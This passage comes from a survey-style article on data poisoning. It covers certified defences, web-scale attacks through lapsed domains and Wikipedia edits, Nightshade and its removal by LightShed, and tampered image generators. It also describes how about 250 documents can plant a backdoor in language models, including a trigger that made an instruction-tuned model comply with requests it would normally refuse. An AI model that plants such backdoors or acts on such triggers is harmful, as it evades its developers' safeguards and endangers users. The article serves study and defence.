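The noise hides the attacker's flips among many random ones. If a procedure nearly always gives one answer on the original labels plus noise, it can't usually give a different answer after a few labels are changed and the same noise is added. With $q = 0.3$ and $p = 0.99$, the certificate covers four flips. Raising $q$ to 0.45 increases this to 80, but a classifier trained on such noisy labels is much less likely to reach a $p$ of 0.99.

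Estimating $p$ by repeated training would take a lot of computation, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a linear least-squares classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. This let them bound $p$ by calculation, without sampling error. On dog and fish photographs, certified accuracy was 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. Levine and Feizi report that this method certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 label flips, less than half the number their own method achieved.

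Rosenfeld and colleagues describe their method as also a certified defence against clean-label attacks, arguing that changing an image so that it no longer fits its label is equivalent to changing the label. But their formula counts label changes with the features held fixed, and a feature collision changes the features. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors using f-divergences, a family of measures for comparing probability distributions, one of which underlies the label-flipping formula.

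### How many label changes can a linear classifier withstand?

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied linear classifiers without a special defence. They defined robustness as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the new labels and gives the target the attacker's class. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so they computed lower and upper limits on it instead.

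The lower limit comes from splitting the data into parts, finding the exact answer for each part, and adding the answers. The sum can't exceed the true answer, because any classifier that works for the whole dataset must also work for each part. The upper limit comes from adding many copies of the target with the attacker's label, training a classifier, and counting the original examples it gets wrong. Changing those examples' labels would make the dataset fit that classifier.

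In one example, changing two labels was enough to make a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% to about 31% of the training labels. The lower limits were much weaker, averaging less than one label on 11 of the datasets. For census data with 80,136 training examples, the average lower limit was 87 labels and the average upper limit was 2,542, so the true number is very uncertain.

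An owner can't use either limit to work out exactly how many labels a real attack would need to change, because the definition ignores how the owner trains. Gupta and colleagues changed the labels behind the upper limit and trained new classifiers, which assigned the target to the attacker's class between 17% and 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. A classifier that fits its training labels imperfectly might also misclassify the target after fewer changes than the lower limit.

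### Denoising with a proof

PureGen and similar purifiers offer no proof. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, added one by applying randomised smoothing to the training images. The owner adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to every image, removes it with an existing diffusion model, and trains a classifier. The owner repeats this with fresh noise and lets the classifiers vote. If the winning class gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, the certificate covers pixel changes up to a total distance of

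$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the distance is $0.25\times 2.33 = 0.58$.

This is a small allowance, because the distance combines the changes to all the training images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every colour value in one CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps out of 255 produces a distance of 1.74, and the standard attack on networks trained from scratch changes 500 images. Computing the certificates required 10,000 models and took 1.7 days on one graphics processor. Accuracy without poison fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased.

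The evidence that this defence stops attacks of realistic size is experimental, since its proof covers only far smaller ones. It stopped the larger attacks in experiments, often with a single trained model. When the victim reused a feature extractor that the attacker knew, denoising with $\sigma = 0.1$ cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 4% or less and barely affected accuracy. When the victim trained from scratch, attacks succeeded 2% to 16% of the time.

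### Following every possible training run

Another approach uses a single model and works out all the weights an attacker could cause it to learn. In 2024, Sosnin and co-authors did this for gradient descent by tracking the lowest and highest possible value of each weight through every training step.

The limit can be calculated by hand for the one-weight model from the early bilevel attacks, which fits $y = wx$ to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) with a penalty of $w^2$. Suppose the attacker can change the first label to any value between 0.9 and 1.1. Starting from $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.05, $w$ is between 0.49 and 0.51 after one update and between 0.764 and 0.796 after three. The model's prediction at $x = 1$ equals $w$, so no such change can push that prediction below 0.76 after three updates.

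These ranges are hard to keep narrow in a large network. The simplest method finds the range of the weight and the range of its gradient separately, then combines the worst cases. It ignores that a higher weight produces a gradient that pushes the weight back down. In the example, this method gives a range of 0.728 to 0.832 after three steps, more than three times as wide as the true one. Over a long training run, the extra width can grow until the range is useless.

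*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses bounds of this kind for poisoning, unlearning and differential privacy. It covers attackers who make limited changes to existing examples and attackers who insert any examples they like. An inserted example could have an extremely large gradient, so a useful bound on its effect requires limiting gradient size, for example by clipping. The paper suggests combining its approach with voting methods.

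Sabanayagam and co-authors used a different simplification for very wide neural networks. As the layers get wider, training such a network becomes more like training a kernel method, for which an optimality condition describes the final model. They combined this condition with a yes-or-no choice for each label to form a mixed-integer program that can be solved exactly. The result is exact for an infinitely wide network and approximate for a real one. In 2026, Gosch and co-authors published certificates for networks that learn from graphs, covering changes to labels and to the graph's structure.

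*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* aims for certificates that are both sound and complete for ordinary training. A sound method certifies only predictions that no permitted attack could change, and a complete one certifies all such predictions. Partition voting is sound but not complete, because it assumes that one poison sample is always enough to control a model's vote.

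### How certified amounts compare with real attacks

With 50 groups on CIFAR-10, partition voting certifies no image against more than 25 insertions, far fewer than the 500 poison samples in the standard test. EPIC's designers found that only about 40 of the 500 matter in gradient matching, but even 40 exceeds this limit. On MNIST, certificates hold against about 450 insertions, less than 1% of the training data, while pGAN's two-class attacks used 20% to 40%.

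Some attacks do use few enough samples. The original feature collision attack needed one when the victim trained only the last layer, and later attacks on a frozen extractor used five or ten. But those victims often had only a few hundred training images. Dividing 500 images among 50 models would leave each with ten, about one per class.

An attack that exceeds the certified amount may still fail. To change the vote with one sample per model, an attacker would need each sample to change the prediction of a model that also trains on hundreds of genuine images. But a targeted attacker can look for inputs with small certificates. With 50 groups on CIFAR-10, fewer than half the test images have a correct prediction certified against ten changes.

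Certified defences lower accuracy and require more computation even when no attack occurs. An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and switching to partition voting with 50 groups would produce roughly six times as many mistakes. Every model in the vote also has to process each new input, and the finite-aggregation tests used up to 4,000 models.

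## 2022–2026: web-scraped data and large models

One person could inspect CIFAR-10 in 46 hours, but at the same pace would need 184 working years to check LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images from the web. Defences that rely on verified examples also require too much checking at this scale. Han and colleagues note that one detector, De-Pois, assumes the owner has verified 20% of the training set, and that its accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as this share shrinks towards 0.5%, which for LAION-400M would still be two million images.

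A large training set could also protect the owner, because a few hundred poison samples make up only a tiny share of it. How much this helps depends on whether an attack needs to poison a certain share of the training set or a certain number of samples.

### Who controls a web dataset

Most attack research assumes that the attacker can get poison into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do this. Large image datasets usually consist of web addresses and captions, because storing and republishing the images would raise costs and create privacy and copyright problems. Each user therefore downloads the images from the listed addresses. The list stays fixed, but the images can change, and some of the web domains have lapsed and are for sale. The team calculated that an outsider could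 have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or of the similar COYO-700M, by buying such domains for $60.

That share of LAION-400M is about 40,000 images, far more than the team's own attacks needed. They replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches images to text. The model gave a chosen image the class they wanted in 60% of cases. In a second test, more than 90% of attacks made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable. The attacker couldn't alter the captions, but could choose which captioned images to replace. The poisoned images didn't have to look innocent, because nobody inspects such a dataset image by image.

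Text datasets have a similar weakness, because developers train language models on periodic copies of Wikipedia, and each copy permanently preserves any vandalism that editors haven't yet reverted. Carlini and colleagues estimated from public edit records that a well-timed attacker could have inserted changes into 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. In practice, bans and limits on the rate of editing would reduce these figures.

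### Nightshade: feature collision against a word

A text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written prompts, is trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that few of those images concern any one subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million images, only about 0.1% are associated with the word "dog", and 92% of nouns are each associated with fewer than 240,000 images. An attacker who wants to spoil only pictures of dogs therefore has to overcome the influence of the dog images, not that of the whole dataset.

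The crudest way to poison an image generator is to add mismatched images and captions to its training data, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. With 1,000 such pairs, the models generated the wrong subject more than 90% of the time. But a program that compares images with their captions detected 89% of the pairs.

Nightshade keeps the captions correct by adapting feature collision. The attacker starts with a genuine dog photograph $x$, whose caption mentions a dog, and an "anchor" image $a$, a typical cat drawn by a text-to-image model. The attacker then looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

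$$\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(a)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\max\big(d(x+\delta,\,x)-p,\;0\big)$$

where $F$ is the feature extractor of an openly available text-to-image model, $d$ estimates how different two images look to a person, and $p$ is the perturbation budget. The second term costs nothing until the change exceeds the budget. The finished image looks like a dog but has the features of a cat, so training on it links the word "dog" to those features.

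Nightshade changes what a model generates for a word such as "dog", whereas the original collision attack changed how a model classified a single photograph. Nightshade needs few samples because their effects on the model are consistent. Ordinary dog pictures vary so much that their gradients partly cancel. The poison samples all combine captions that focus on dogs with image features close to those of a typical cat, so they push the weights in much the same direction. Poison made with Glaze, an earlier tool that alters pictures to protect an artist's style, lacked this consistency and needed about 800 samples.

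Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on one model trained from scratch on a million images and on three existing models updated with 100,000 new images. With 50 poison samples, 70% to 80% of the pictures showed the wrong subject, and with 200 samples more than 84% did. Poison computed on one model succeeded on the others 72% to 90% of the time. Rewording the prompt gave little protection. In one test with 100 samples, the attack succeeded 85% of the time for the poisoned word and 76% for the words closest to it in meaning, such as "puppy" for "dog". For words distant in meaning the rate was 5%, no higher than a clean model's error rate.

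These small numbers depend on how much related clean data the model trains on alongside the poison. For the model trained from scratch, the number of poison samples needed stayed at about 2% of the number of related clean images. With an average of 2,260 related images per subject, about 45 poison samples were enough. If the same ratio held for all of LAION-Aesthetic, spoiling "dog" would take at least 12,000 poison samples. The three existing models had already learned each subject from nearly a million images on average, but the update contained few clean images to counteract the poison. If "dog" was as common there as in LAION-Aesthetic, the update had only about 100 clean images related to it. The results are therefore more worrying for companies that regularly update a model than for those that train one from scratch.

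When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 subjects with 100 samples each, the attack also damaged the model's pictures of unrelated subjects. The 25,000 poison samples made up a fifth of the data used to update the model, alongside 100,000 clean images, so this result provides little evidence about the effect of small amounts of poison.

### Detecting and removing the protection

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as an app and proposed it as a deterrent against companies that train on artists' work without permission. They argued that it would be useful even if companies learned to detect it, because they would then have to leave out the altered images, as the artists wanted.

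This argument fails if a company can clean the images instead. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, exploited the fact that anyone can run Nightshade. A company can run its own pictures through the app and collect as many pairs of original and altered images as it likes. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how the method uses them. An autoencoder learns to ignore what a picture shows and to output only an estimate $\hat\delta$ of the added perturbation. If the entropy of that output, a measure of how varied its values are, exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the image and subtracts the estimate:

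$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

In tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images with no false positives, and a single trained model also recognised perturbations from other tools. The general-purpose filters that Shan's team tried missed more than half of the poisoned images. LightShed did better because it could be trained on unlimited examples of the attack it was meant to detect. SAGE also uses known examples, but it has only two confirmed poison samples.

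*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ordinary image-editing models can remove such protections even without training on paired examples.

The LightShed team hopes its work will lead to stronger tools for artists. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* takes LightShed's success as a sign that existing perturbations are too regular, and experiments with more varied ones. Better tools would protect only pictures not yet published, since companies can keep copies of older ones and remove the perturbations whenever a new removal method appears.

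### Language models and 250 documents

Earlier work on poisoning language models assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

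The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They followed the standard recipe of about 20 tokens of text per weight, so larger models trained on more text. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. The poison was 100, 250 or 500 documents scattered at random through the training text. Each contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

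The team measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, which is higher when the words are harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant visibly garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text but was no better protected.

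Two further experiments also suggested that the number of poison samples matters more than their share of the training data. In the first, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poison rates from 0.1% to 5% gave similar results after training on the same number of poison samples. The second experiment added poison during fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with requests it would normally refuse, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poison samples needed.

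These results seem to conflict with Nightshade, where attackers needed more poison when there was more clean data. A likely explanation is that clean data protects a model only when it contradicts the poison. The web is full of pictures that link "dog" to real dogs, but ordinary text rarely contains the attacker's trigger, so it rarely teaches the model to ignore the trigger. The fine-tuning experiment fits this explanation. Its extra clean data consisted of harmless requests, while the number of harmful requests the model learned to refuse always equalled the number of poison samples. The experiment therefore didn't test what would happen if a developer added many more refusals.

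Schwarzschild's group had already found that the poisoned share of the training data is a poor measure for comparing image attacks. For backdoors in language models, that share seems close to irrelevant, at least within the range tested. The models tested had at most 13 billion weights, which is small for a commercial model, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as acting harmfully in a particular situation, would take more poisoned documents.

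They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the fine-tuning that commercial models undergo. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Earlier studies give mixed evidence. Zhang and co-authors found in 2024 that gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning, but their larger models had trained on less text than is standard. Hubinger and co-authors found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but had not planted them in the first stage of training.

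### Why plain text is enough

Souly and colleagues needed no hypergradients, surrogate models or feature collisions. Much of the work in the image attacks went into keeping the labels correct, the changes faint and the target image unaltered. Someone who writes a web page faces none of these restrictions. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so whoever writes a document supplies both the input (the text up to and including the trigger) and the label (the text that follows). The BadNets attacker of 2017 had the same control and also needed only a simple trigger.

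Careful optimisation still helps when the owner inspects the data or when the attacker can't choose the labels. For example, a filter for meaningless text might remove documents full of gibberish. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and co-authors, who used gradients to craft training text that teaches a model to give a particular response to a particular prompt. The text contains neither the prompt nor the response, so a search for the prompt would find nothing. In Nightshade, optimisation reduced the number of samples needed from around 1,000 to around 100 and the share caught by the caption check from 89% to 47%.

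### Image generators that pass on a backdoor

In the generative attacks of 2017 to 2019, the attacker ran the generator. Developers now run image generators themselves to produce extra training data, and often download ones published by strangers. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tampered generator could pass a backdoor to classifiers trained on its images.

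An attacker can add a faint trigger to every picture of one class, such as airplanes, and train a diffusion model on the result. The generator learns the trigger as part of what airplanes look like. A developer who uses it to generate airplanes gets correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, and a classifier trained on them learns a clean-label backdoor. With a generator trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked between about 60% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the kind of trigger.

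Training a modern generator from scratch can take hundreds of hours of computation, while fine-tuning an existing one takes about an hour. When the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on triggered pictures without other changes, the backdoor succeeded only 2.5% of the time. The model compresses images and smooths out fine detail, which erases the trigger much as diffusion purifiers erase poison. The team then designed a trigger that survives blurring, changed the training objective to preserve it, and reported a substantial improvement.

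Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) object in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that most earlier backdoors in diffusion models work only if the attacker controls the random noise from which the model starts, which is unrealistic when the model runs on someone else's computer. Their tampered generator works without this control. It produces malicious pictures of one chosen class at a rate the attacker sets in advance, and behaves normally for the other classes. They report high success rates against classifiers trained on its output, including classifiers of Canadian and US road signs.

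A tampered image generator gets round defences that work only against a limited number of poison samples. Partition voting on CIFAR-10 can certify predictions against tens of insertions, but the generator can put a trigger into every synthetic picture of a class. A developer who uses a downloaded diffusion model to purify training data also has to trust the model's maker.

### Campaigns outside the laboratory

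All the attacks above took place in experiments. Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that someone had exploited lapsed domains by August 2022. They looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed. The team checked a sample of a few thousand domains and found none that looked malicious.

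Artists have openly taken up poisoning. Users downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and according to the University of Cambridge, it and Glaze together had almost nine million downloads by June 2025. These figures measure demand for protection, but not how many altered pictures ended up in a training set or affected a model.

A more hostile campaign, Poison Fountain, began in January 2026. It asks website operators to add links that feed poisoned data to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism reports that its members work for major US AI companies, but the claim comes from an anonymous source who spoke to The Register. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, the organisers consider AI too widespread for regulation to work.

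The 250-document study inspired the campaign, according to The Register's report, *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. The study's backdoored models produced normal text unless the trigger appeared, so the study doesn't support the report's claim that it showed a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. A campaign to make models worse for everyone is an indiscriminate attack, and such attacks have needed far more poison to do much damage to neural networks. Futurism likewise describes serious damage as possible in theory, if the campaign reaches a large enough scale.

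Some measures that people call poisoning have a different purpose. Schneier's *AI Data Poisoning* describes a Cloudflare feature meant to waste unwanted crawlers' computing resources by leading them through a maze of realistic but irrelevant AI-generated pages.

### Checking where data comes from

Provenance checks test whether training data is what its supplier says it is. Carlini and colleagues recommended that dataset makers publish a cryptographic hash for every image, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The downloading program can then discard any altered image. Six of the datasets they studied now provide hashes, and the team added a check to the most popular download program. Three large datasets released after the team first published its warning did not include hashes.

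Strict hash checks also discard a lot of genuine data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Websites often resize or re-encode their images, which changes the hash. A perceptual hash tolerates such changes, but an attacker can design a poison sample that passes the check.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when to edit one, or holding each copy back while editors correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

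Hash checks can't detect poison that was already present when the data was first collected. Artists apply Nightshade to a picture before posting it, a poisoned web page may never have had a clean version, and whoever tampers with a generator can publish a valid hash for it. For general web crawls, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a captioned image only if it appears on many different sites, so an attacker would have to control many sites at once.

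In the European Union, developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will also have a legal duty to guard against poisoning. Once the AI Act's rules for these systems apply, Article 15 will require measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components used in training. It doesn't prescribe a particular defence.
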